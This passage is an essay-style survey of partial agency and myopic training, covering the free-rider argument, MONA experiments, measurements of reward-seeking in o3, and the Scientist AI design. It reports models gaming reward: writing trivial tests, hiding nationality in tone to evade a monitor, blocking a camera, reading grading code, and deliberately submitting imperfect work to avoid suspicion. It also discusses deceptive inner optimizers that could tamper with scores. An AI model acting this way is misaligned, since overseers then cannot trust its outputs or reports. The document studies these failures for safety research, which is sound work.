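Some philosophers think the effects of holding a belief should count when deciding whether to hold it. Susanna Rinard argues that we should evaluate beliefs by the same standards as anything else, which can include their practical consequences. *Counterfactualism Handout* defends a view that takes into account what would be the case if you held the belief. It rejects the rule that you should believe what is in fact likely given your evidence, and responds to the objection that its view permits forming beliefs in response to bribes.

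The Leap example is the best case for this position. If Bob wants to survive, he has an excellent reason to be confident, and if he is confident, he will be right. William James wrote of such cases in 1896, "Believe, and you shall be right, for you shall save yourself".

Konek and Levinstein can agree that Bob should become confident if he can, but they say his reason is practical, like the reason someone might have to believe their partner is faithful when the evidence suggests otherwise. The two sides therefore often agree about what to do, but they disagree about whether beliefs have a separate standard that a person can fail to meet while doing the best thing available.

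Even someone who chose some beliefs for their consequences would need to form others without regard to consequences. Emily can see an advantage in the bribe only if she already believes that the children will respond to her credence. If she had adopted that belief for its effects too, she would have no reason to expect the bribe to work.

### Whether accuracy is only a means

In response to *Partial Agency*, Shah objects that accuracy is only a means to other goals, which suggests a different explanation of these cases. On this account, Emily refuses the bribe because she wants to know where the child is, perhaps to avoid bumping into them, and she doesn't care about reducing her total error for its own sake.

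This explains why people stop pursuing accuracy when it no longer helps them, but it leaves open Demski's question of why they pursue it by revising their beliefs rather than by changing the world to match them. Someone who wonders whether the back door is locked may find it easier to lock it than to remember, and either way they end up with an accurate belief. If accuracy were simply a means, we might expect the process that forms our beliefs to use both methods. In practice, people lock the door because they want it locked, and then update their belief to match.

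Demski accepted that we cut off the pursuit of accuracy when it "goes too far", but said nobody has a neat account of what that means. Demski also wondered whether optimization is the right way to describe a pursuit that works in only one direction. Shah's explanation fits machine learning less well, because designers often make accurate prediction the goal of training, with no further goal to limit it.

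*Partial Agency* suggests that this one-way process is fundamental to full agency, because an agent needs accurate beliefs to use its influence well. Demski was less sure in the discussion, because the best model of a full agent may be an updateless one, which never revises its beliefs. Demski settled on the weaker claim that agents closer to full agency often want some of their parts to be more partial.

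## Why learning processes tend to reward partial optimization

In *Partial Agency*, Demski argues that selecting for payoff produces partial agents by default because of how learning processes assign credit. A choice may affect many later scores, but the learning rule credits it for only some of them. If an agent accepts a lower score now to make later questions easier, the rule counts the loss against that choice but may credit the later gain to something else.

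### The free-rider argument

Suppose a forecasting system makes two predictions a day. In the morning it publishes a probability of rain by noon. The true probability is 50% every day. If the published figure is at least 60%, the city cancels an outdoor market. In the afternoon the system predicts whether the market square will be crowded. The square is never crowded after a cancellation, and otherwise has a 50% chance of being crowded.

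The system contains two hypotheses, small programs that each make forecasts, and it publishes a weighted average of those forecasts. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened and then rescaling. The log score is the natural logarithm of that probability. If a hypothesis scores 0.1 less than its rival, the update therefore multiplies its odds by e^(−0.1), or about 0.9.

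One hypothesis, the manipulator, always forecasts a 71% chance of rain, which gets the market cancelled. The other, the free-rider, forecasts 50%. Both know by the afternoon whether the city has cancelled the market. Their average log scores are:

| | Morning | Afternoon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulator, market cancelled | −0.79 | 0 | −0.79 |
| Free-rider, market cancelled | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
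| Free-rider, market open | −0.69 | −0.69 | −1.39 |

Cancelling the market raises both hypotheses' scores by 0.69 each day, but only the manipulator loses the 0.1 needed to bring the cancellation about. The other hypothesis, the free-rider, therefore gains weight. If the odds start at 9:1 in the manipulator's favor, they are even after about 22 days and 1:9 after 44. The published forecast starts at 69% and falls below 60% after about 24 days, so the market reopens. The system's average score starts at −0.77 and approaches −1.39 as the free-rider's weight grows.

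So Bayes' rule has made the system's total score worse, but it has also made the rain forecasts honest, which is presumably what the designers wanted.

A learning rule can discourage manipulation through a channel it doesn't measure, but only if the manipulation lowers a score that the rule does count. Influencing the afternoon requires a bad rain forecast, which the rule penalizes. If the manipulation didn't lower any such score, the odds would stay at 9:1.

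The same pressure can act within a single question. In the startup example, publishing a forecast of 80% made the actual probability 68%. A hypothesis that assigned 68% would beat one that assigned 80% by about 0.04 in log score on average, even though publishing the 80% forecast made the event more predictable for both.

Demski first made the argument about neural networks. Suppose part of a network gives a slightly worse answer to one example, and this makes a later example easier. Training weakens that part for the worse answer. On the later example, training strengthens every part that helped produce the right answer, including parts that did nothing to make the example easier. If the part that gave the worse answer gains less from the later example than it lost on the earlier one, it weakens until the manipulation stops.

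Gradient descent also misses the gain for a more basic reason. The later example reaches the training program as plain data, with no record of how the network influenced it, so the program computes gradients as if someone had applied a stop-gradient to that data.

Manipulation can survive training if the same part of the network both makes the later example easy and exploits it, because that part then gets all the credit. Demski thought this would usually be fragile, but made an exception for inner optimizers. If an inner optimizer is a capable planner, other parts of the network may lack the information to exploit the situations it sets up, so training could keep strengthening the optimizer.

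### Solomonoff induction and independent data

Shah's explanation of partial agency started from an ideal form of training that would simulate the whole history of the universe, score the agent at the end, improve it, and repeat. An agent trained this way would learn to use every channel of influence, including other agents' predictions of what it will do. Real learners get smaller pieces, such as a labeled example or the record of one game. They usually treat these pieces as independent, so they miss the effect of one piece on the next.

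But the free-rider argument doesn't depend on this assumption. It also applies to Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor whose hypotheses are all possible computer programs, with more initial weight on shorter ones. These programs can represent any computable dependence between today's forecast and tomorrow's data. However, the predictor updates by Bayes' rule, which scores each program on its own predictions, regardless of how much weight it had when the system published its forecast. A program that shifts the forecast gets no credit for the shift, and a low-weight program that predicts the results equally well can overtake it.

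Demski therefore called independence a red herring. Shah replied that it was just an especially clear example of a broader claim that any learner inside the world it learns about must miss something the ideal process would catch. The two views are compatible, but the free-rider argument is more specific about how learning can penalize a strategy that would help the whole system.

### Which feedback belongs to which decision

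Reinforcement learning can reward the manipulation because it credits an action for its effect on later rewards. Suppose a program gives the morning forecast credit for the whole day's score. It would learn to publish 60%, which lowers the morning score by only 0.02 on average and still cancels the market. Its total would be −0.71, compared with −1.39 for honest forecasts.

To learn from rewards, a program has to know which rewards to connect with which actions. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) describes this as a longstanding challenge for the field. Demski's 2019 post *The Credit Assignment Problem* defines credit assignment more broadly, as turning feedback into improvements in a strategy with interacting parts.

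The learning systems that John Holland began to study in the 1970s already had a free-rider problem. These systems consisted of many small rules that activated one another. Rules that produced good outputs received credit and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated them. But a rule could accumulate credit by activating useful rules without contributing anything itself. One group of researchers stopped crediting individual rules and instead selected whole sets of rules by their overall performance.

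Selecting whole strategies works well if the designers can run each strategy from start to finish and compare the totals. A program learning as it goes has a harder problem. It might take the critical action at step 12 and receive the payoff at step 32, with many other actions in between. It also sees only what happened after the actions it took. Demski discusses several ways to connect actions with rewards, each of which relies on some assumption:

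- **Episodes.** The program assumes that rewards in one game or task depend only on actions in that game or task.
- **Recurring situations.** The program credits each reward to all the actions that came before it. Useless actions get credit too, but these errors average out if the same situations keep coming back.
- **A model.** The program learns to predict future reward and credits an action if the prediction rises after it.

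One design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber doesn't require episodes or recurring situations. The program decides when to evaluate its recent changes, and it undoes them if its average reward has fallen below its lifetime average. Demski compares undoing the changes to a person getting amnesia after every rough period. The design still assumes that good strategies reliably earn more than the program's past average. If rewards fall steadily no matter what the program does, it will keep undoing its changes and learn nothing.

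Learning to predict is easier than learning to act because the outcome shows what the prediction should have been. If it rains, any forecast that gave rain a higher probability would have scored better. A reward doesn't show what a different action would have earned. Demski concluded that learning to act depends on another source for this information, usually a part that learns to predict.

The acting part's goals must then be kept from influencing the predicting part. If actions got credit whenever predicted reward went up, and the acting part could raise the predictions directly, it could get credit without getting any reward. Demski also suspected that relying on a model always makes an agent myopic in some way, which would mean that no learning process rewards full agency, but called these ideas intuitive and didn't give them a high probability.

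### The dispute over evolutionary algorithms

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate programs, copies the ones that score best, and makes random changes to the copies. The commenter Ofer argued that the free-rider argument should not apply to these algorithms, because a program that makes its future tests easier should do better on those tests and leave more copies.

Ofer's example had two rounds. In round one the answers were random, so no program could beat chance. But some programs had a large value of one parameter, and their predictions made round two easier. Ofer expected those programs to win round two. Demski asked why they would, since every program in the population faces the same round two and benefits equally. Ofer agreed that the example was wrong and in November 2019 withdrew the broader claim that evolutionary algorithms produce farsighted programs by default.

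The claim would hold if each candidate had its own copy of the world, such as a simulated city in which it ran alone. The manipulator would then score −0.79 a day and the free-rider −1.39, because no one would cancel the free-rider's market. The manipulator's odds would grow by a factor of about 1.8 a day, rising from 1:9 to even within four days.

Demski accepted that full optimization is possible in a simulation that the designers can restart, but objected that this changes the problem. A robot learning in a real building, for example, can't go back and try another strategy from the same starting point. Ofer also made a point that doesn't depend on the withdrawn argument: a farsighted program could be dangerous if it appears during training, even if selection would eventually remove it. In the market example, for more than three weeks the manipulator controls whether the market opens.

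### Evolving to extinction

Biological evolution, like imitation among firms, rewards doing better than competitors. A gene spreads if its carriers reproduce more than carriers of alternative genes, so it can spread by harming others as well as by helping its carriers. Demski imagines a gene that makes the air harder for everyone to breathe, but slightly less so for its carriers. This gene would spread even as the population shrank.

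Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Evolving to Extinction* gives a real example from mice. Some males carry a gene on the Y chromosome that causes them to have only sons, all of whom inherit it. An ordinary male has equal numbers of sons and daughters. If carriers mate as often as other males, they have twice as many sons, so the ratio of carriers to other males doubles every generation.

Suppose one male in a thousand carries the gene. After 10 generations, about half of males carry it, and only a quarter of the next generation's births are female. After 20 generations, only one birth in 2,100 is female. The shortage of females hurts all males equally, so it puts carriers at no disadvantage relative to other males. Yudkowsky mentions speculation that the gene stays rare in real mice because groups in which it spreads die out. Selection between groups would then penalize the shortage of females,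 which selection within a group does not.

*A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation* (2020) shows how this can happen in soil microbes. The microbes release enzymes that break down organic matter into food that any nearby microbe can absorb. If a mutant devotes a share x of its resources to making enzymes, its growth rate is

(1 − x) · F − m

where F is the growth that the available food supports and m is the death rate. F depends on how much enzyme the whole population makes, but one mutant in a large population hardly changes it. With F held fixed, the slope in x is −F, so making less enzyme is always an advantage. Each generation makes less than the last until the population starves. In small populations, chance sometimes lets the enzyme makers win.

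Like a small firm in a large market, each mutant has almost no influence on its environment, but the population as a whole has a great deal. Selection can therefore favor traits that drive the population extinct, which biologists call evolutionary suicide. *Approaches to Macroevolution* (2017) lists possible examples, including selection for large bodies in mammals and self-fertilization in plants. The evidence comes mostly from models, and a 2019 study of predators, *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*, notes that empirical researchers have given the idea little attention.

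Bayesian learning can go wrong in a similar way. The free-rider wins only because it can predict the effects of the manipulation as well as the manipulator can, and Demski considered a case where it can't. Suppose the hypotheses can write messages in a log that people read, and one hypothesis uses the log to get people to do something the others don't predict. If it gave this event a probability of 90% and its rivals gave it 1%, its odds against them rise by a factor of 90. Making the world easier to predict for all the hypotheses equally would not have changed the odds.

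Hypotheses that both cause surprises and predict them can therefore take over the system. If one of them predicts perfectly and starts with a weight of one in a thousand, the system can lose at most 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000) in total log score before it catches up. But people then keep doing what that hypothesis leads them to do. If several such hypotheses surprise one another, even the best of them may predict badly, and the limit gives less protection.

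Some readers objected that a hypothesis in probability theory is only a statement and can't write messages. Demski replied that a hypothesis in a working system may be code that does various things. Even without a log, a hypothesis can affect events through the decisions people base on its predictions.

### How traits spread without being rewarded

Evolutionary biologists use the Price equation to calculate how selection changes the average level of a trait. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the same equation for training AI models. Let s be the amount of the trait in an output and ω the factor by which a training step multiplies that output's probability. If the trait score of each output stays the same, the change in the average is

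Cov(ω, s)

the covariance of the two. A trait spreads if outputs that have it tend to become more likely, whatever the reason. The equation also applies to the market example if we use hypotheses in place of outputs. The shared gain from an easy afternoon multiplies both weights equally, so it disappears when the system rescales them. The manipulator's cost remains, and its share falls from 90% to about 89% on the first day.

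Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic problems that came with a hint from the user, which was sometimes wrong. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The equation closely predicted how the influence of wrong hints on the model's answers changed during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

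With these methods, a trait can spread without contributing to the reward, because training also reinforces traits that happen to occur alongside the ones that earned it. To predict whether training will produce partial agents, we therefore need to know which traits occur together in successful outputs, as well as what the reward measures.

### Simpler agents and agents that behave as if myopic

Hubinger doubted that training would usually produce partial agents, even if it penalized manipulation. Ignoring a channel is mathematically odd, so a program that optimizes through every channel might be simpler to specify. Solomonoff induction and many other learning processes would then favor that program from the start.

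Demski replied that a simpler manipulator would still lose eventually. Suppose the manipulator's program is 20 bits shorter than the free-rider's, so it starts with odds of about a million to one in its favor. If it loses 0.1 a day by manipulating, the odds would take 139 days to become even, instead of 22. This supports Demski's claim about the long run, but real training may stop much earlier.

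Hubinger's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that an agent with long-term goals might behave myopically in training, either because it discounts later rewards or because it is deceiving its trainers. Suppose one hypothesis is an agent that forecasts rain honestly for now so that the city will trust it later. It gets the same score as the free-rider every day, so the odds between them never change. If the agent started with million-to-one odds in its favor because it was simpler, it keeps them. Demski agreed that the free-rider argument doesn't rule out such agents.

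*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies this point to reinforcement learning. Training strengthens patterns in a model according to the behavior they cause, and different motivations can cause equally successful behavior. A model might want reward for its own sake, want influence after training so that it can pursue a long-term goal, or follow narrow habits that happen to earn reward. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that models with identical behavior in training could behave very differently once people use them.

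Training biases that don't depend on behavior, such as those toward simplicity or speed, then matter a great deal. A bias toward simplicity may favor one general goal over many separate habits. A bias toward speed may favor the habits, or a direct desire for reward, because a model with a long-term goal has to work out each time why earning reward would help. Training also doesn't test every possible behavior, and many current models probably finish it without trying some ways of cheating that would have earned more reward.

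More varied training could make general strategies more likely. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, uses a toy model to compare reward-seeking, which means reasoning about how to get reward, with behaviors that earn reward without such reasoning. In the model, reward-seeking comes to dominate if the training tasks are diverse enough, even when it starts out very unlikely. It works across many tasks and is reinforced on all of them, while a narrow habit is reinforced only where it applies.

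## What experiments show about ignored channels

According to the free-rider argument, a system will usually leave a channel alone if training gives it no credit for using that channel. To test this, researchers can build a task in which using the channel improves performance, train a system with a learning rule that ignores the channel, and check whether the system uses it. A system that doesn't may simply have failed to discover the channel, so the clearest tests use very simple tasks, where any learner that got credit for using the channel would soon do so.

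### Adding an outer loop to training

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built two such tasks in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive "hidden" if a behavior would improve a learner's score but the learner acts as though it wouldn't. They tested whether a routine change to the training method could reveal a hidden incentive, even if the scoring stayed the same.

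In one task, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best prediction for each in any single round is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Suppose both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1. A program that always predicts zero has an average total squared error of 2. If it instead always predicts just over 0.5 for the second number, its average error on that number rises from 1 to about 1.25, but its error on the first number disappears, so the total falls to about 1.25.

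Programs trained by gradient descent alone almost never exploited this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way to tune settings such as learning step size. It trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. Each learner still followed the same gradient between replacements, but large populations often learned to predict more than 0.5.

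The other task is a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move. The table shows the program's reward in the current round.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round and 1 less in the next. The learners' discount factor was zero, so they should have defected every time, and without the outer loop they almost always did. With population-based training they often cooperated, especially when the population was large and selection was frequent. Unlike these learners, the pricing programs that learned to keep prices high were designed to take future profits into account.

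Each learner had its own copy of the task, so a learner that cooperated got the benefit itself and was more likely to survive selection. This is the condition under which Ofer's claim about evolutionary algorithms would hold.

Learners sometimes cooperated even when selection followed every round, so each score covered only one round. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the last round too, and so gets 0, while an established defector gets −0.5. Selection therefore tends to favor cooperators, although no learner can raise its current reward by cooperating. An evidential decision theorist makes a similar comparison in Newcomb's problem, treating the act as evidence about something already settled.

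This can happen without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues gave the same task to a Q-learning program that also had a discount factor of zero, and it cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. To get this result, they had to start the program with a false memory of a bad outcome from defecting and a first round that followed cooperation. Without these, it always learned to defect.

### Swapping contexts

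To fix this, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the task after every round. Cooperating then helped whichever learner arrived next, which removed most of the cooperator's advantage in selection. In both tasks, unwanted behavior fell nearly to its level without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

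The remedy failed in a more complicated simulation of a news site. The site had ten types of user and ten types of article, and a small neural network predicted which article each user would click. Users became more interested in the topic of the article the site put at the top. User types that liked the top article also came back more often. The network could therefore improve its accuracy by learning users' tastes, by changing those tastes, or by driving away users who were hard to predict.

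With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but they also changed users' interests more and replaced the user base faster. Compared with ordinary recommenders at the same accuracy, they caused more change above 60% accuracy and less below it, which suggests that only fairly capable learners could exploit the incentive. Swapping contexts didn't noticeably reduce the changes, and it made learning harder for recommenders without the outer loop. Krueger and colleagues think swapping was unsuitable because the copies of the site became so different that what worked on one no longer worked on another.

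The researchers built the users' reactions into the simulation, and even ordinary recommenders changed their users, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how much real news sites change their readers. It does show that a method for making training more efficient can increase the use of a channel the designers thought they had excluded. A designer who checks only the inner learning rule could miss this.

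### Looking one step ahead with an overseer's foresight

A system that counts only immediate rewards ignores the later benefits of many useful actions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a way to keep some of the benefit of planning without rewarding the system for the later results of its actions.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts action i to increase

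r_i + c·r_(i+1) + c²·r_(i+2) + …

where c is the discount factor. MONA replaces all the later rewards with an overseer's estimate, A_i, of how useful the action will be:

r_i + A_i

The overseer, which may be a person or another model, makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can learn to take an action whose benefit comes ten steps later only if the overseer can see in advance why the action is a good idea.

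MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a series of actions that its designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval, for instance by persuading the overseer that a bad action is a good one.

They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same feedback.

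A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, read a programming problem, wrote ten test cases, and then wrote a program to pass them. It got one reward for writing correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and another for passing them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second reward easy to get. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on a separate set of good tests that the model never saw. The researchers ran each method ten times. They told the model it was a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and they suspect this affected how it learned.

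In a loan-review experiment, the same model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always matched the correct decision, while a rule based on the applicant's cash flow was right only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than is possible without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalize, because the model had learned to hide the information in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably, but when the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", it warned that the same income left "very little disposable income". Changing the nationality had little effect on the MONA model's decisions, and that model scored about as well as a model can without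 the information.

**Pushing boxes.** In a small grid world with two boxes, an agent gets a reward for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera with one box can push in both. Agents that optimized over enough steps learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended.

The researchers could vary the overseer's foresight in the grid world. When they added random errors to the approval, agents had to optimize over more steps to do the task well, which brought them closer to the horizon at which they would start blocking the camera. Even with large errors, agents at some horizons performed well without blocking the camera.

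### How the excluded channel can return

The result of the loan experiment depended on where the approval came from. In a variation, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model decide on the loan from the agent's summary, and used the quality of that decision as the approval. The agent still optimized only one step ahead, but it learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, because the fixed copy used this signal to make decisions that scored better.

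MONA had removed the agent's incentive to help its own later self, but this form of approval rewarded it for helping the copy. Through the approval, the score again depended on how the summary affected the loan decision. To exclude a channel, designers therefore have to check everything that goes into the score, as well as how far ahead the agent looks.

One run of the loan experiments also complicates the idea that the monitor taught the model to hide information. The researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's feedback, so the model got a reward for mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

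Even when MONA works, an agent can't learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a mistake and later considered it brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have found it. In Go, the score measures exactly what the designers want, so there is little reason to accept this limitation. The case for MONA is stronger when the score is flawed and nobody can reliably judge the agent's longer plans.

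MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write a program that recognizes each test and prints the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, since closer monitoring would probably be enough. Their language-model experiments had only two steps, so they are weak evidence about agents that work for days.

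### Dai's objection and Hubinger's reply

Both sets of experiments examine what training rewards. They don't establish what goals a trained model has, because myopic training doesn't guarantee myopic cognition. Wei Dai's comment on *Partial Agency*, that a capable enough program might overwrite the stored correct answer, concerned those goals. This could happen even if training never rewards the model for influencing later questions.

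Suppose training produces an inner optimizer whose goal is to minimize the error that the computer records for the current answer. This model answers many kinds of questions well, because that is usually the easiest way to keep the recorded error low. Once it understands the computer well enough, it might find it easier to output a string of characters that exploits a bug in the program that reads its answers, take over the machine, and change the record. Dai credited the researcher Alex Turner with raising this worry earlier.

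Hubinger agreed that this was possible but said it would surprise him. He expected inner optimizers to have goals that are simple and easy to state in terms of what they directly observe. Evolution, for instance, gave animals an aversion to pain rather than a desire to spread their DNA, because that desire would require a sophisticated understanding of biology. A goal about a memory location in a computer seemed to him more like the goal of spreading DNA. He made an exception for models that deceive their trainers to pursue some other goal. Such models might tamper with the record, but he considered that a separate problem.

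Dai replied that if the training data is varied enough, a model with a simpler goal will sometimes score worse than one that cares about the recorded error, so enough training should eventually produce the latter. Dai also thought a deceptive model might well appear first.

Errors in the data make this reply stronger. If 2% of the stored answers are wrong, a model whose goal is to give true answers will lose points on those questions, while a model whose goal is to match the stored answers can learn to predict some of the mistakes. Another commenter pointed out that a model could also acquire the second goal after training. Its goal might at first be accurate answers, but after it learns that a memory location always holds the same value as the accurate answer, the goal might gradually shift to the memory location.

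### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

Seven years later, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested part of this disagreement on large language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They asked whether models do what their users and developers want or what they think their grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers, will reward. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader change its behavior.

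A reward-seeking model can be absolutely myopic, since it may want only a good grade for its current answer. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model also behaves exactly like one that wants to help them. To distinguish the two, the researchers had to make the model believe that the grader rewarded something different from what the developers wanted.

They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. For one copy, the documents said that the grader prefers one style of programming and users prefer another. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. If R is how often a copy uses the first style, the measure of reward-seeking is

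R(grader prefers it, users don't) − R(users prefer it, grader doesn't)

A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader. (For most of their results, the researchers used the difference in log-odds, which allows fairer comparisons between common and rare behaviors.)

Reversing both preferences matters because models infer one party's preferences from another's. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given documents saying that European law required a certain style. It inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. Giving two parties opposing preferences removed this ambiguity. In a test on short programming tasks, the method then correctly identified whether the researchers had trained a model to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership.

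Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little during training. This suggests that later versions had become more responsive to the grader in particular, not just to anything they read.

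Matters of style are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had promised its supervisor something and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with each figure based on about 300 trials.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty | Told the reverse |
|---|---|---|
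| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The change in beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and by about 70 in the late one. The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so they didn't teach it to be dishonest. Documents that said the grader rewards honesty made it much more honest, even though they also said that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite.

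Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, and to a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the version trained to cheat.

These results count somewhat against Hubinger's expectation. To act on a belief about an automated grader, a model needs some understanding of the process that evaluates it, which is more than an aversion to something like pain. But doing what the grader rewards is very different from overwriting the grade. The cases closest to overwriting that Højmark and colleagues mention are versions of o3 that searched for and read the grading program in up to a third of trials on some tests. They also cite an Anthropic report of a model that obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately imperfect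 solution to avoid suspicion.

The method also can't distinguish models that pursue a good grade for its own sake from models that pursue one to protect some other goal, such as avoiding further changes to their values. The second kind are the deceptive models for which Hubinger made an exception, so the results are compatible with much of what he said.

The experiments also have more ordinary limits. The tests cover only programming tasks, and the trend was stronger in some than in others. The two sets of documents might differ in some way the researchers overlooked. A model may also recognize a test and give the answer the testers seem to want. The researchers planted the beliefs through training instead of stating them in the instructions partly to avoid this.

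### Whether reinforcement learning generally has this effect

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the study with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. vigji did not find the same rise in reward-seeking. Olmo and o3 differ in both the model and the training, so the results don't contradict each other, but reinforcement learning evidently doesn't make every model more reward-seeking.

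The diversity of the training tasks could explain such differences. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, diverse tasks favor reward-seeking. Each time reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, task diversity has to rise by a roughly constant factor for reward-seeking to still win. Researchers could test explanations like this one with Apollo Research's framework for measuring the training pressures behind a trait. Its developers, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, have checked it on more than one model and training setup.

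Even when reward-seeking rises during training, something else may have earned the extra reward. Soubki and colleagues trained a very simple program to choose from a fixed list of actions, some of which they labeled as having a trait. The reward depended only on an action's quality. They kept the reward the same and changed only how often the trait went with quality. The trait became more common when it went with good actions and less common when it went with bad ones. Reward-seeking could likewise have spread in o3 because it accompanied some other habit that training rewarded. To find out, researchers would have to change how the two go together during training, which is much easier with a list of labeled actions than with a large language model.

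## Training that takes no signal from a prediction's effects

Designers who want a predictor to ignore its own influence have to check every part of training, because an outer loop or an overseer's approval can reintroduce a channel they excluded. The most developed attempt at this is the Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as a safer alternative to AI agents that plan and pursue goals across almost all human tasks. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out formal requirements for the design's central component, a predictor, and argues that a predictor meeting them would be safe, but doesn't report a working system.

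The predictor may know that its predictions have effects, but its training should never reward it for using those effects. The predictor shouldn't act like the footballer in LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game.

### The design

The predictor estimates how likely a statement y is, given a statement x. It learns from a fixed set of n records, D_n. A program first rewrites the raw text so that every record is true. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims on its website that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, and the program records only that the society made this claim in 2025. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems go in as facts. To explain the society's claim, the predictor has to estimate whether it is true, and can also consider other causes, such as the group's beliefs. The aim is to learn from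 human writing without imitating the writers' goals.

Training pushes the predictor, Q, toward the Bayesian posterior

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

where P_0 is a prior over possible causal models of the world that favors simpler ones. The training objective is zero if Q equals P_n on every question and positive otherwise. Once the designers have chosen the prior and the data, each question has one correct answer, and nothing the predictor does can change it.

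This has to hold even when a prediction affects what it predicts. The Scientist AI treats the published forecast as a variable set by intervention, in the sense of the do-operator. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes training questions that ask for the probability of an event "if you were to output q". The startup's chance of raising money depends on the analyst's forecast, so the correct answer is 0.68 for q = 0.8 and 0.6 for q = 0.6. The predictor can't improve its score by choosing a different q, because q is part of the question.

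The last requirement is that training must not favor a predictor because of the actual or expected effects of people using its answers. This applies to the objective, the updates and the choice among checkpoints (versions saved during training). *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) warned that a predictor trained to reduce its future errors could learn to bias its answers so that engineers give it more computing power.

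One way to meet this requirement uses a stop-gradient:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D_n) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

The first term trains the predictor's explanations of the data. The second trains its forecasts to agree with those explanations, and the stop-gradient prevents the forecasts from changing the explanations. So training can't change the predictor's explanation of what causes bank runs just to make it agree better with forecasts of future runs.

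### Consequence-invariance

Bengio and colleagues also want a definition that applies to the predictor's answers, whatever the training code looks like. They consider reshufflings of possible worlds. A reshuffling σ matches each possible world one-to-one with a world that has the same past, and it leaves the prior probability of every event unchanged. If y is a statement, σy is the statement that describes the reshuffled event. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

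Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such σ and every question, provided that the reshuffled question is also one the predictor can answer.

In an interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio gave the example of an election forecast that people trust so much that they vote for whichever candidate it names. Suppose that nothing in the past favors candidate A or candidate B, and that the prior treats forecasts for either one alike. One reshuffling then exchanges a win for A with a win for B, and a forecast for A with the same forecast for B. Consequence-invariance requires that

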